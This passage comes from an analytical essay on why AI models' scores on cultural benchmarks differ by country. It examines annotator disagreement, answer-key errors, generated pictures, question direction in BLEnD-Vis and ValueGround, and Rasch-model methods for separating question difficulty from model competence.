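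A stronger test would keep only the questions on which all annotators agreed and check whether the country gap shrinks. Outsiders can't easily do this, because mair-lab's public release of *CulturalVQA* includes the pictures and questions but not the answers. Withholding the answers prevents models from learning them, but it also means other researchers can't check them.

### Weaker checks on difficulty

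Awal and colleagues also checked difficulty without the human scores, using question length as a proxy. Average length varies only from 8 to 12 words between countries, which they call too little for a firm conclusion. With 11 data points, the correlation of about −0.5 they found for GPT-4o is compatible with anything from −0.85 to slightly above zero, so the check could easily have missed a real effect.

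A country with fewer reference answers might also get lower scores, because having more answers makes the marking more lenient. The correlation between the number of reference answers and model accuracy was between −0.3 and 0.2, depending on the model. This is some evidence that uneven marking doesn't explain much of the gap between countries. It is little evidence about the difficulty of the questions, because the number of answers depended on how many annotators were available. The number of different answers would have been a better measure of leniency, since five identical answers make the marking no more lenient than one.

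The benchmark's human scores are a better proxy for difficulty. Awal and colleagues used them to check whether questions on some subjects, such as food or rituals, were harder than others. Human scores for every subject fell between 71% and 75%, and they concluded that difficulty was unlikely to explain the models' uneven results across subjects. Human scores by country vary much more, from 56% to over 80%, so by the same measure the country tests are not equally hard.

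The mix of topics could be one reason. GPT-4o got 82 to 87% of the questions about celebrations in the traditions and rituals categories right, but only 57 to 59% of those about beliefs and customs. It would therefore tend to score higher on a country whose writers happened to receive many festival pictures.

### When people from one country disagree

A low human reference score can mean that the questions are ambiguous or that the country is too diverse for a single answer key. Awal and colleagues read the disputed questions for Nigeria and Rwanda and found examples of both.

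For one Nigerian question, annotators had to name what people in the picture were beating, "in the local parlance". Their three answers were Ìlù, Igba and drums. Ìlù is a Yoruba drum and Igba an Igbo drum, so the first two annotators may each have given the right word for their own community. The mistake was to write the question as if Nigeria had one culture and one local parlance.

For one Rwandan question, annotators had to say in which part of the country the crops in a picture grow more. They answered Gisagara, Gicumbi District and Nyamagabe. The crop may grow in all three, or some annotators may have been guessing, as their instructions told them to do when they didn't know. Either way, the question breaks the rule that there should be one correct answer, and the disagreement doesn't seem to reflect a cultural difference. Awal and colleagues suspect that such questions contributed to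 Rwanda's low human score.

The drum question can stay if the answer key accepts both words or the question names the community. Deleting it because people disagreed would remove knowledge that a test of Nigerian culture should include, and repeated deletions would leave a test of only what all Nigerians share. The crop question should be removed unless its author can supply evidence for the answer.

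Telling the two cases apart on a larger scale requires knowing who gave which answer. Disagreement that follows language or region is more likely to come from diversity, while disagreement that looks random probably means the question is vague or too hard. CulturalVQA recorded its annotators' countries but not their age or gender. It also asked them after each answer whether they thought it was correct. Different answers from three annotators suggest diversity if all three were confident, and guessing if they were hesitant.

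Disagreement also makes GPT-4o's small shortfall in Rwanda less reassuring. If location questions lowered the human score while GPT-4o matched one of several accepted answers, the 10-point gap understates how far the model trails Rwandans on the well-posed questions.

### Faulty answer keys

An error in the answer key can also cost people marks, even when they agree with one another and with the model. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report for an Arabic-centred language model, describes an audit of 15 Arabic benchmark sets. The audit removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%), including 0.6% of a set about Arab cultures and 18.2% of a medical set. For about half of the removed items, at least two of the three judges found the key's answer incorrect. Translated benchmarks were especially prone to errors because translation can change which answer is correct.

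Uneven error rates in the answer key are enough to create a gap between countries. If the key is wrong for 10% of one country's items and has no errors for another's, a model that correctly answers 70% of the items for each country will score about 63% and 70%. Papers interpret some differences that are no larger than this seven-point gap.

An audit of benchmark items can introduce bias if it covers only those that models get wrong. The audit in *Jais 3* could not detect faults in items that all the selected models had answered correctly. Such an audit misses items where the answer key and the models share a stereotype about a country. Auditing only the lowest-scoring country also tends to find errors that lower its score, and correcting them narrows the gap even if the other country's answer key is just as bad. Both countries' items need the same scrutiny, including those that models get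 right.

Scores also depend on the software that extracts answers from a model's replies. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a case in which a program could extract an answer from only 44% of the replies that a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, gave on a test of truthfulness, and counted the rest as wrong. The paper's remedy is to require that the program can read at least 95% of replies. A country comparison should meet this threshold in each country separately, since replies in some languages may be harder to parse than in others.

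### The NormAd audit

Correcting individual answers isn't always enough, because the rule that generated them may not fit the question. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, found this problem in NormAd-ETI, a text-only benchmark of 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. For each story, a model answers whether someone's behaviour is acceptable, with the options Yes, No and Neither. Depending on the condition, the prompt also includes a specific rule of etiquette, a country with a general value, or only the name of a country.

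The correct answer for 797 of the stories is Neither, which the benchmark calls Neutral. The benchmark pairs each of these stories with a rule from a culturally different group of countries, so Neutral means that the rule has no bearing on the story. In one example, a guest greets the host and thanks her before leaving, and the rule is about dressing neatly. A model given both can identify them as unrelated. In the country-only condition, however, the prompt includes the story and the word "Peru" but not the rule. The correct answer is still Neither because the rule is unrelated to the story, but the model cannot determine that without the rule.

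Singh and colleagues tested seven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. On average, the models labelled 47% of the Neutral stories correctly when given the rule, 14% when given the country and value, and 5% when given only the country. Their overall accuracy in these conditions was 78%, 61% and 55%. Given only the country, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 96% of the Yes stories and 91% of the No stories right but none of the Neutral ones, for a total of 65%. A model with perfect knowledge of etiquette that never answered Neither would score 69.5%, so Gemini's 65% is close to the most it could score without guessing at a hidden rule.

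The audit then scored separately the two judgments that the single answer combines, whether the rule applies to the story and whether the behaviour is acceptable. It used Youden's J, which is the share of positive cases that a model gets right plus the share of negative cases it gets right, minus 1, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. From the full-rule to the country-only condition, average J fell from 0.63 to 0.05 for whether the rule applies and from 0.88 to 0.53 for acceptability. The drop in acceptability is also real and suggests that the models are worse at judging etiquette when given only a country's name, but the original score mixes it with an artefact of the key.

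Telling models what "Neither" means doesn't solve the problem. It raised their accuracy on "Neutral" stories by 33 percentage points when they could see the rule, but by only 12 points when they saw just the country, and it lowered their accuracy on "Yes" and "No" stories.

Results by country also depend on which version of NormAd is used. NormAd had already appeared in a corrected version, which rewrote 219 of the 797 Neutral stories. For all 797, the old version lists the country that the story came from, and the new version lists the country that the model sees. The story about the polite guest came from Austria, but the model sees Peru, so a wrong answer counts against Austria in the old version and Peru in the new one.

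Singh and colleagues collected no new human labels, and the benchmark has no human reference score for the country-only condition. Collecting one for a few dozen Neutral stories would be inexpensive. If Peruvians who see only the story and the name of their country also say that thanking a host is acceptable, the answer key is wrong, and the models' answers are not evidence that they lack knowledge about Peru.

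## Asking the same question about every country

Human reference scores can show that one country's questions are harder than another's, but they don't make the questions equally hard. A more direct approach is to write one template, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in {country}?", and fill in each country's name. People from each country then supply the correct answers to their version of these parallel items.

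Parallel items give every country the same mix of subjects, which matters because some subjects can be much harder than others. On BLEnD-Vis, the template-based benchmark by Tan and colleagues, twelve models averaged 67% on text questions about work life and 44% on those about family. If one country's questions were all about family and another's were all about work life, the first country could score 23 points lower even if the models knew both countries equally well. Templates also apply each author's habits to every country, so an author who likes obscure questions makes the test harder for all of them.

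Asking the same question about every country also makes comparisons more precise, because an analyst can compare two countries question by question, as they would compare two models on the same test. Suppose a model answers 100 question templates for each country and gets 70 right for country A and 50 for country B. It answers 45 templates correctly for both countries, 25 only for A and 5 only for B. The 95% margin of error for the 20-point gap is then about 10 points, compared with 13 if the two countries had unrelated questions.

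Even when the question is the same for every country, the correct answers, wrong options and any pictures differ. *MiSCHiEF* (2026), a benchmark for matching pictures with captions, uses pairs of captions that are identical except for the country name. Only the picture can show which caption is right, so if the pictures are clearer for some countries than for others, the scores will be uneven.

### Questions that fit some countries better than others

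*BLEnD* (2024), the text-only benchmark behind BLEnD-Vis, covers everyday life in 16 countries and regions. Native speakers wrote questions about their own culture, and the team then asked people elsewhere the same questions. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object that some questions don't suit other countries. One BLEnD item asks for the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving. Others, such as what young Spaniards usually drink at a nightclub, have no single right answer and invite clichés.

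Identical wording therefore doesn't guarantee equal difficulty. BLEnD's question codes appear to record the language of each template's author, so an analyst could check whether models do better on questions about the United States when an English speaker wrote the template.

Branco and colleagues also object to naming the country in the question, since users rarely do so when they ask about their own country. They had nine students write questions about Portugal without naming it, and compared the resulting 327 questions with 232 BLEnD questions adapted to Portugal. Both sets were text-only and in Portuguese. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36% of the students' questions right, but 78% when it was told to assume a Portuguese context. On the BLEnD questions, it scored 55% with or without that instruction.

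They conclude that leaving the country out makes a better test of cultural alignment. That may be true if alignment means assuming the right country, but naming the country makes a better test of knowledge. Their guidelines for question writers give, as a good example, a question asking what year the republican revolution took place, which nobody can answer without knowing the country. Gervásio 70B, a version of Llama with extra training on Portuguese, scored 40% on the students' questions, against 26% for the original Llama. With the instruction, it scored 61%, against Llama's 63%. The extra training seems to have made the model more likely to assume Portugal, without teaching it more about the country.

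### BLEnD-Vis in detail

Tan and colleagues started with BLEnD's 500 English templates and the answers that people in each region had given. GPT-4o kept the templates whose answers a picture could show, such as foods and sports, and rejected those about things like dates or ages. Seven of the 320 it kept had too few distinct answers for a multiple-choice question, which left 313.

GPT-4o then reversed each question so that it named the thing and asked for the region. Three annotators checked the results, and the team corrected 39 of them by hand. For example, a question about family holidays had become "During which occasion is {answer} celebrated?", which does not ask for a region. Finally, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated 4,916 pictures, one for each answer in each region.

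The finished benchmark has 21,782 questions in each of three forms, all with four options. One set of questions concerns running, which is the recorded answer for Ethiopia's most popular summer sport:

- **Region to thing:** the question asks for the most popular summer sport in Ethiopia, and the options are volleyball, running, swimming and badminton.
- **Thing to region:** the question asks where running is the most popular summer sport, and the options are Spain, Ethiopia, Azerbaijan and Indonesia.
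- **Picture to region:** the options are the same four regions, but the question says "this sport" and comes with a picture of running.

The twelve models averaged 54% from region to thing, 52% from thing to region and 70% from picture to region. GPT-4o scored highest in all three forms, with 70%, 63% and 92%.

Newer systems do much better on BLEnD's own text questions, which name a region and ask for a thing associated with it. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition that used these questions in local languages, GPT-4.1 scored 95% for the United States, 83% for Assam and 80% for Azerbaijan. The top system scored about 99% for all three. But BLEnD's answers are public, so the top system's high scores may be partly due to prior exposure to them.

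### How the direction of the question changes the gap

When questions about the same underlying facts are asked in different directions, the gap between the United States and Algeria is 14 points from region to thing, 41 from thing to region and 28 from picture to region.

| Region | Region to thing | Thing to region | Picture to region |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9% | 77.4% | 80.9% |
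| China | 61.9% | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| Northern Nigeria | 44.4% | 48.3% | 67.1% |
| Ethiopia | 43.8% | 37.5% | 64.7% |
| Algeria | 50.7% | 36.8% | 53.3% |
| Gap, United States minus Algeria | 14.2 points | 40.7 points | 27.5 points |

These differences are too large to be sampling noise. Even if all the questions from one template count as a single observation, the margin of error for the gap is only about 8 points. Correcting for guessing widens the gap, with the United States scoring 70% and Algeria 16% on questions that go from thing to region.

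The ranking of the regions also changes with the form of the question. Algeria ranks 11th of 16 when the question goes from region to thing, 15th when it goes from thing to region, and last when it uses pictures. It is 6 points ahead of Northern Nigeria in the first form but 12 points behind in the second, so a developer who saw only one of these forms could reach a different conclusion about which region needs more work than one who saw only the other.

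This doesn't show in the average over all regions, which differs by only 2 points between the two text forms. Neither direction is always harder overall. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025) tested GPT-5 on WorldCuisines, a benchmark of food pictures, and the model scored 93% at choosing the dish's name and 78% at choosing its country. When Kim and colleagues tested the same model with other food pictures, it scored 64% for the name and 88% for the country. The two tests differ in their pictures and probably in how the models had to answer, so neither result establishes which kind of knowledge is stronger.

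Turning a question around changes what a model needs to know. A model that knows preschoolers in West Java eat jelly can answer the question about West Java. To answer where jelly is a common preschool snack, it also has to know that jelly is less typical in Greece, North Korea and Assam. How often the model has met each region now matters as well. In the notation of probability:

P(region | thing) ∝ P(thing | region) × P(region)

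Suppose a model has learned that a dish is twice as typical of Algeria as of the United States, but its training data covers American food twenty times as often as Algerian food. The model can pick the dish when asked about Algeria, but when it is given the dish and asked for the country, the odds favour the United States by ten to one.

Tan and colleagues suspect default guesses, which would have a similar effect. The pattern fits the United States, which gained 12 points from the change of direction, and Algeria and North Korea, which each lost 14. It fits other regions less well. Northern Nigeria gained 4 points and Indonesia 6, while Spain lost 3.

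Tan and colleagues' other evidence for default answers is weaker than it looks. Models chose the same wrong region with and without the picture in 8.1% of the North Korean questions and 2.0% of the American ones, which they take as a sign of entrenched bias against less-documented regions. But the gap exists because the models made more mistakes on North Korea. When they got a question wrong both times, they repeated the same wrong answer in 24% of the North Korean cases and 25% of the American ones.

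### Wrong options and missing answers

In the region-to-thing form, the wrong options are answers that people in other regions gave to the same question. This keeps them plausible, but how easy they are to rule out depends on the region. West Java is part of Indonesia, yet the benchmark treats the two as separate regions, and the sampling rule allows each to supply wrong options for the other. North and South Korea raise the same problem. The United States has no such close neighbour among the 16 regions, which alone may make its items easier.

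Tan and colleagues removed questions for which one of the other listed regions could also be correct, but some doubtful ones remain. One asks where skiing is the most popular winter sport. The answer key gives the United Kingdom, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose the United States both with and without the picture. Tan and colleagues use this as an example of systematic bias, but skiing is popular in the United States too, so the model's answer is not unreasonable. Questions like this lower the scores for less famous regions whenever a famous one is a defensible wrong answer.

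The number of questions also varies, from 998 for Northern Nigeria to 1,761 for Assam, so the test isn't strictly parallel. Northern Nigeria has the fewest because BLEnD's participants there more often replied "I don't know" or declined to answer, and Tan and colleagues discarded such replies. The missing answers are unlikely to be random, because people tend to skip questions that are obscure or don't suit their region. Removing those questions probably leaves an easier set. But if the participants were also unsure about many of the remaining questions, the answer key may contain more errors, which would lower the models' scores.

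A fairer comparison of two regions would use only the templates with answers from both and give each template equal weight. This would be simple, since each question's code identifies its template.

### Pictures from an image generator

The prompt used to generate each BLEnD-Vis picture contained the original question, the answer and the name of the region, so the generator could put clues to the region in the background, such as buildings, clothes or landscapes. A model that recognised these clues could answer correctly without knowing the fact. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-32B was asked where chess is the most popular sport without a ball. It answered North Korea from the text but correctly chose Greece from the picture. Chess looks much the same everywhere, so the background probably helped.

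Part of the gap on the picture questions may reflect how recognisable the image generator makes each region. A vague picture of Algeria would make a question harder, while a stereotyped picture of Ethiopia could make one easier. Tan and colleagues warn that high scores on these questions can be misleading.

*Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025) tested the same generator on social activities in 16 countries, using the very similar prompt "A photorealistic photo of {activity} in {country}." Language models listed what each picture should contain, such as clothing, objects and ways of interacting. On average, the pictures contained 40% of these elements for the five countries in the Global North and 35% for the eleven in the Global South. The pictures for the Global South also had slightly more incorrect elements (50% against 46%) and scored slightly higher for exaggeration.

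These differences are small, and some may come from the method, because the language models that wrote the lists may know less about the Global South. Malakouti and colleagues checked their scores against judgments by people from the countries, but only for three other generators. Algeria was not among the countries tested. China did well across the six generators in the study, which fits its results in BLEnD-Vis, where it ranks third on questions that go from thing to region and first on questions with pictures.

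In *Back to the Communities* (2025), several groups of participants reported that generated pictures of their own country included elements of other cultures. If a picture of West Java looks partly like somewhere else, a model can recognise everything in it and still choose the wrong region.

To compare their generated pictures with real photographs, Tan and colleagues found a photograph on the web for each of 100 facts and tested three models on both sets. The models averaged 76.3% on the photographs and 74.7% on the generated pictures, a difference of five answers out of 300. They averaged 55.0% on pictures from an older generator, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

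This is good evidence that the new pictures are no harder on average, but weak evidence about individual regions. If the generated pictures lowered accuracy by 15 points in four regions and raised it by 3 in the other twelve, the average would fall by only 1.5 points. The published results have no regional breakdown, and one would be imprecise. With 100 facts across 16 regions, each region has about six, which gives its accuracy a margin of error of more than 30 points. The older generator's results show how much picture quality can matter. A 21-point loss that affected Algeria but not the United States would account for most of the 28-point gap between them.

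The annotators also judged a sample of 500 generated pictures and rejected 27, or 5.4%. One rejected picture was supposed to show northern Iran as a family destination but showed a family in a generic forest. Another showed a landscape that didn't look like Qabala in Azerbaijan. The annotators were research assistants who looked up unfamiliar concepts online, so they may have missed errors that a local person would notice.

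Yerukola and colleagues used stricter checks for NormViz. They recruited 212 people from the 16 countries it covers, got three judgments on each pair of pictures, and kept only 3,272 of 8,456 candidate pairs. The rejection rates aren't directly comparable, because a NormViz pair also failed if the annotators disagreed about the custom. The three models they examined scored 2 to 21 points lower on real photographs than on generated pictures, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. This seems to contradict the BLEnD-Vis result, but real photographs made up only 7% of the NormViz pairs and didn't necessarily show the same customs as the generated pictures. The BLEnD-Vis comparison is cleaner because it uses the same facts for both kinds of picture, though it is much smaller.

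### ValueGround and identical pictures

ValueGround, by Wang and colleagues, avoids uneven pictures by using the same ones for every country. It draws on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about their attitudes. For each question, two pictures represent opposite answers. A model receives the question, the name of a country and the two pictures, but not the answers in words, and must choose the picture that better matches how people there tend to answer.

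To make a pair of pictures, one AI model plans a scene that suits both answers, and an image generator draws a neutral version. A second model writes instructions for two small edits, one for each answer, and a third checks the result. For a question about children's responsibility in the family, the pictures differ in whether a child does chores such as feeding the dog. Human reviewers rejected pairs that differed in irrelevant ways or contained giveaways such as text, flags or check marks. The final benchmark has 224 questions with two pairs each, one made with OpenAI's models and one with Google's.

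Wang and colleagues tested six models on 13 countries. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 70.2%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lowest, at 56.7%. Blind guessing would score 50%. Averaged over the models, the United States was the easiest country at 68.8%, followed by Germany, Great Britain and Australia. Mexico was the hardest at 58.1%, just below Turkey and India. Correcting for guessing lowers the United States to 38% and Mexico to 16%, which widens the gap between them from about 11 points to 21.

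The models saw the same pictures for both countries, so different pictures can't explain the gap. But the same picture could still be easier to interpret in the context of one country than another. The four people who rated a sample of the pairs came from China and Germany, so their ratings don't establish that Mexicans or Nigerians would see the same attitudes in the pictures.

Two controls help show where the difficulty lies. In the matching control, models were given both answers in words and had to match them to the pictures. They averaged 86.5%, so they could usually tell what the pictures meant. In the text-only control, they chose between the written answers for each country and averaged 72.8%, compared with 62.6% for the pictures. Most of this difference remained on questions where the model had matched the pictures correctly, with scores of 64.9% for pictures and 72.6% for text.

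The pictures don't seem to have caused the country gap either. Countries that were easier in text also tended to be easier with pictures, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.94 for the six models. For each country, the appendix lists how often a correct text answer became wrong with pictures and how often a wrong one became right. The difference is the net loss in accuracy.

| Country | Accuracy with pictures | Right in text, wrong with pictures | Wrong in text, right with pictures | Net loss |
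|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68.8% | 21.8% | 6.6% | 15.2 points |
| Germany | 68.3% | 19.5% | 7.5% | 12.0 points |
| India | 58.9% | 19.7% | 10.7% | 9.0 points |
| Mexico | 58.1% | 22.7% | 9.3% | 13.4 points |

Models lost slightly more on the United States than on Mexico, so the gap between the two was about 2 points larger in text. These figures are approximate because the average loss is 12 points in the appendix but 10 in the main results. Still, the models did worse on Mexico than on the United States even when given only text, so the gap does not depend on images.

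### Reducing survey answers to two options

One possible cause of the performance gaps is the answer key, which differs between countries even though the questions and pictures are the same. Many survey questions have more than two possible answers, so Wang and colleagues kept only the two ends of each scale, calculated the average response in each country, and counted the end nearer that average as correct.

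Suppose the scale runs from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), with a midpoint of 2.5. A country with an average of 1.3 clearly leans towards agreement. A country with an average of 2.4 gets the same label, although its people are almost evenly divided. The label can even contradict the majority. If 60% of people choose 2 (agree) and 40% choose 4, the average is 2.8, and the correct answer becomes "strongly disagree". If a country's people are divided on many questions, its answer key will be less meaningful, and models will probably score lower on it regardless of how well they know the country.

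Country averages in ValueGround are often close to the middle of the answer scale. In a fifth of the 2,865 combinations of country and question, the average is within 6.1% of the scale's length from the midpoint, or between about 2.3 and 2.7 on a four-point scale.

Wang and colleagues examined whether close calls explain why models change their answers between text and pictures. They divided the combinations into five equal groups by distance from the midpoint. Models changed their answers in 33.3% of cases in the closest group, 30.6%, 29.6% and 28.0% in the next three, and 30.1% in the farthest. This weak relationship supports their conclusion that close calls explain only part of the drop from text to pictures.

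This analysis doesn't show whether close calls explain the country gap. A model that gives the same wrong answer in text and with pictures counts as consistent, so a country could have many unreliable labels without many changed answers. The paper doesn't report accuracy by distance from the midpoint, or how many close calls each country has. Recalculating the scores for Mexico and the United States without the closest fifth would be a more direct test. If the gap shrank substantially, much of it would come from the answer key.

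Another useful check would be to ask the questions without naming a country and mark the answers against each country's key. A model that gives answers typical of the United States whichever country is named would score well on the American key and worse on the Mexican one. If the scores without a country name showed the same 11-point gap, the models' usual answers would be enough to produce it, even if the models contained accurate information about Mexico.

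## Separating question difficulty from model competence

Most existing benchmarks use different questions for each country, so their results mix the difficulty of the questions with the competence of the models. The Rasch model, a simple statistical model, shows that comparing several AI models on the same questions can only partly separate the two afterwards. Separating them fully requires outside information.

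### The Rasch model

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch published the model in 1960 for school and intelligence tests. It says that the log-odds of a correct answer equal competence minus difficulty:

log( p ÷ (1 − p) ) = θ − b

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's competence and b is the item's difficulty. If competence equals difficulty, p is 50% and the log-odds are 0. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to log-odds of 0.85, and 90% to 2.20. One extra unit of competence raises an accuracy of 50% to 73%, but an accuracy of 90% only to 96%.

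In school tests, each pupil has a single ability score, θ. Measuring country gaps requires giving each model a separate θ for each country, because its competence may be high for Brazil and low for Nigeria.

### Why a gap shared by all models has no unique cause

Suppose the Nigerian items are all about Nigeria and appear on no other country's test. Take any estimates that fit the results, choose any number k, and add it both to every model's competence concerning Nigeria and to the difficulty of every Nigerian item:

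(θ + k) − (b + k) = θ − b

Both versions predict the same probabilities, so no set of results can distinguish them. If every model does worse on Nigeria by the same amount in log-odds, the questions about Nigeria may be harder, the models may all know less about the country, or both. Testing many more models or writing many more questions of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the shared gap but wouldn't explain it.

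Software for fitting the Rasch model still reports a competence and a difficulty estimate for each country because it fixes k by convention. One convention sets the average difficulty of each country's items to zero, which attributes the whole shared gap to competence. Another sets the models' average competence to zero for each country, which attributes the whole gap to difficulty. Readers can therefore interpret "difficulty-adjusted" country scores only if the paper states which convention it used.

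### What a comparison of models can show

Suppose two models answer the same questions about countries A and B, but the performance gap between the countries is larger for one model than for the other.

| Model | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% (log-odds 0.85) | 50% (0.00) | 0.85 |
| Model 2 | 60% (0.41) | 55% (0.20) | 0.20 |

Each gap contains the same difference in difficulty between the two tests, so subtracting one gap from the other removes it:

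(θ₁A − θ₁B) − (θ₂A − θ₂B) ≈ 0.64

From country A to country B, model 1's odds of a correct answer fall by more than half, from 7:3 to 1:1, while model 2's fall by less than a fifth. This difference is the model-by-country interaction, and difficulty common to both models can't produce it.

The interaction doesn't show which model is unusual. Model 1 may be weak on B or very strong on A, and both models may be weak on B. Adding more models helps, since one that differs from ten others is probably the unusual one, but it doesn't explain the gap that all eleven share.

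An interaction also has a wide margin of error because it combines four scores. With 200 questions per country, the margin for the 0.64 interaction is about 0.57 if the four scores are independent. With 100 questions, it is about 0.8, so the result could easily be due to chance. Both models answer the same questions, so an analyst who has the individual answers can usually narrow these margins.

The interaction is larger for InternVL and GPT-4o on CulturalVQA. The gap between the United States and Ethiopia is 1.89 log-odds for InternVL and 0.47 for GPT-4o, a difference of 1.42 with a margin of error of roughly 0.7.

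### When the calculation goes wrong

Using overall accuracies, as above, works only if the models don't guess, no score is near a ceiling, and the two countries' questions have a similar spread of difficulty.

Guessing narrows gaps, most of all at low scores. If the questions in the example had four options, correcting for random guessing would raise model 1's gap to 1.10, model 2's gap to 0.27, and the interaction from 0.64 to 0.83.

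Near the ceiling, small changes in accuracy produce large changes in log-odds. Going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, more than the whole interaction in the example, yet on a 100-question test the difference is one answer. Errors in the answer key cause a less obvious problem. If the key is wrong for 5% of a country's items and the models never match the wrong answers, a model that should score 98% gets 93%, which lowers its log-odds by 1.29. A model that should score 60% gets 57%, which lowers its log-odds by only 0.12. The faulty key therefore creates an interaction that looks like a special weakness of the better model. These problems matter more each year as leading models pass 90% on older benchmarks.

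If the spread of item difficulty differs between countries, overall accuracies can show an interaction between model and country even when neither model is relatively better on either country. Suppose model 1's competence is one unit higher than model 2's for both countries. Country A's items all have the same difficulty, and the models score 73% and 50%. Half of country B's items are very easy and half are very hard (3 units below and above model 2's competence), so the models mostly succeed and fail on the same items, and they score 55% and 50%. These accuracies give an interaction of 0.80. Fitting the Rasch model to the individual answers avoids this problem by estimating a separate difficulty for each item, but it can't be done for benchmarks that publish only accuracies.

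Fitting individual answers still assumes that every item separates strong test-takers from weak ones equally sharply. Psychologists call this sharpness discrimination, and a common extension of the Rasch model estimates it separately for each item. If B's items discriminate poorly, perhaps because many are ambiguous, the models' scores on them will be closer together, which again produces an interaction. There is some reason to worry about this, because Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found that the discrimination of translated questions had a rank correlation of only about 0.10 between languages. Noise probably doesn't explain this, since on the maths benchmark the discrimination estimates from two random halves of the models, tested in one language, correlated at 0.61.

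### A Chinese and an American model on BLEnD-Vis

Results for two models on BLEnD-Vis, the template-based benchmark of everyday life, show how much the comparison depends on using log-odds. Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Molmo-7B-D, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. The table compares each model's accuracy on the picture questions about China with its accuracy over all 16 regions.

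| Model | China | All regions | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.3% | 84.9% | 10.4 | 1.27 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 | 0.66 |
| Average of 12 models | 82.2% | 69.8% | 12.4 | 0.69 |

Qwen's advantage on China is slightly smaller than Molmo's in percentage points but nearly twice as large in log-odds. The log-odds difference is easier to see in the error rates: Qwen's is 69% lower on China than overall, and Molmo's is 41% lower. Neither scale is simply correct, but percentage points make a strong model's performance look more even across countries because it has little room to improve on its best ones.

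The interaction between Qwen and Molmo is 0.61, or 0.59 after correcting for guessing with four options. Its margin of error is about 0.3 if all the questions are independent, but each picture appears in four or five questions, so it could be nearly 0.6. Question difficulty also varies more across the 16 regions together than within China alone, which probably inflates the interaction somewhat. So Qwen seems relatively strong on China, as one might expect of a Chinese model, but the evidence is only moderate. Molmo's gap is about the same as the average model's.

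Tan and colleagues contrast Qwen's score of 95% on China with its 67% on Algeria. That gap is 2.28 in log-odds, compared with 1.40 for the twelve-model average. About 0.9 of the gap is therefore specific to Qwen, while the rest is common to the models and could come from harder Algerian questions.

The example of the opposite pattern is weaker. Molmo scored 85.0% on the United States and 83.6% on China, while the average model scored 80.9% and 82.2%. The interaction is 0.20, about the size of its margin of error even if every question is independent. Google's PaliGemma2-10B has nearly the same interaction. Two American models leaning the same way suggests that American developers' systems favour the United States, but establishing this would take more models.

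### Anchors, human answers and parallel items

To explain the shared gap, an analyst needs something external that rules out adding k. School testing usually uses anchor items, which appear on two tests and which the analyst treats as equally difficult on both. Once the anchors are fixed, making B's items harder by k would also make the anchors harder, which would conflict with the results on the anchors.

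Anchors are harder to find for country gaps because they have to test the competence being compared. Suppose both countries' tests include photographs in which the model must count chairs. These items would show whether the model sees equally well in both tests, but not how much it knows about B, so k could still be added to the difficulty of B's cultural items and to the model's cultural competence. A useful anchor would be a pair of items, one about each country, that experts have reason to consider equally hard, such as facts that schools in both countries teach at the same age. Others may dispute that judgment, but they can at least inspect it.

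Human answers can also be used to measure question difficulty if people in A know their country as well as people in B know theirs. Suppose people from A get 90% of A's items right and people from B get 80% of B's. The human gap is 0.81 in log-odds, so difficulty would account for nearly all of model 1's gap of 0.85. In percentage points, the human gap is 10 and the model's is 20, so difficulty would account for only half. Because the two scales can lead to different conclusions from the same scores, an analyst should choose one before looking at the results.

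On CulturalVQA, GPT-4o falls short of the human reference score by 0.39 log-odds for Rwanda, 0.76 for Nigeria and at least 1.09 for Iran. The shortfalls for Iran and Nigeria are almost equal when measured as a ratio, but Iran's looks larger in log-odds. The samples are too small to be sure of this difference.

Using parallel items assumes that each template is equally hard for every country. This can be wrong for a single template and still hold roughly on average, if templates that are too hard for a country such as Algeria are balanced by others that are too easy. Whether they balance depends on how much the difficulty of individual items changes between versions.

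### Differential item functioning

In testing, an item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability.

Psychometricians distinguish differential item functioning (DIF) from impact, which is a real difference in ability between groups. If pupils in one city do better on most maths items because they have had better teaching, that is impact. An item shows DIF when it is harder for one group than for equally able members of another, as a sum about quarters and dimes might be for pupils in Delhi compared with pupils in Chicago. The item is biased only if the extra difficulty comes from something the test isn't supposed to measure. The coin sum would be biased on a maths test, because knowing American coins is irrelevant to arithmetic, but not on a test of American daily life.

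No statistic can show whether an item is fair. The usual procedure is to flag items statistically and then have subject experts and people from the affected group read them. Some flagged items are fair. Unfair items can also go unflagged if the whole test has the same fault.

A question can show differential item functioning (DIF) without being biased, though people often confuse the two. If BLEnD-Vis questions about China are easier for Qwen than for an American model with the same overall accuracy, those questions show DIF. That doesn't make them biased, because they are meant to test knowledge of China. The model-by-country interaction is DIF averaged over all the questions about a country.

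### How far translated questions shift

Dhar and colleagues measured DIF across language versions of two text-only benchmarks. MGSM has 250 arithmetic problems in 11 languages. Global MMLU has 400 multiple-choice questions per language on subjects such as medicine and the humanities, and they used seven of its languages. They tested about 100 freely downloadable models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on both benchmarks. The groups they compared are therefore language versions rather than groups of people, and the same models are tested on every version.

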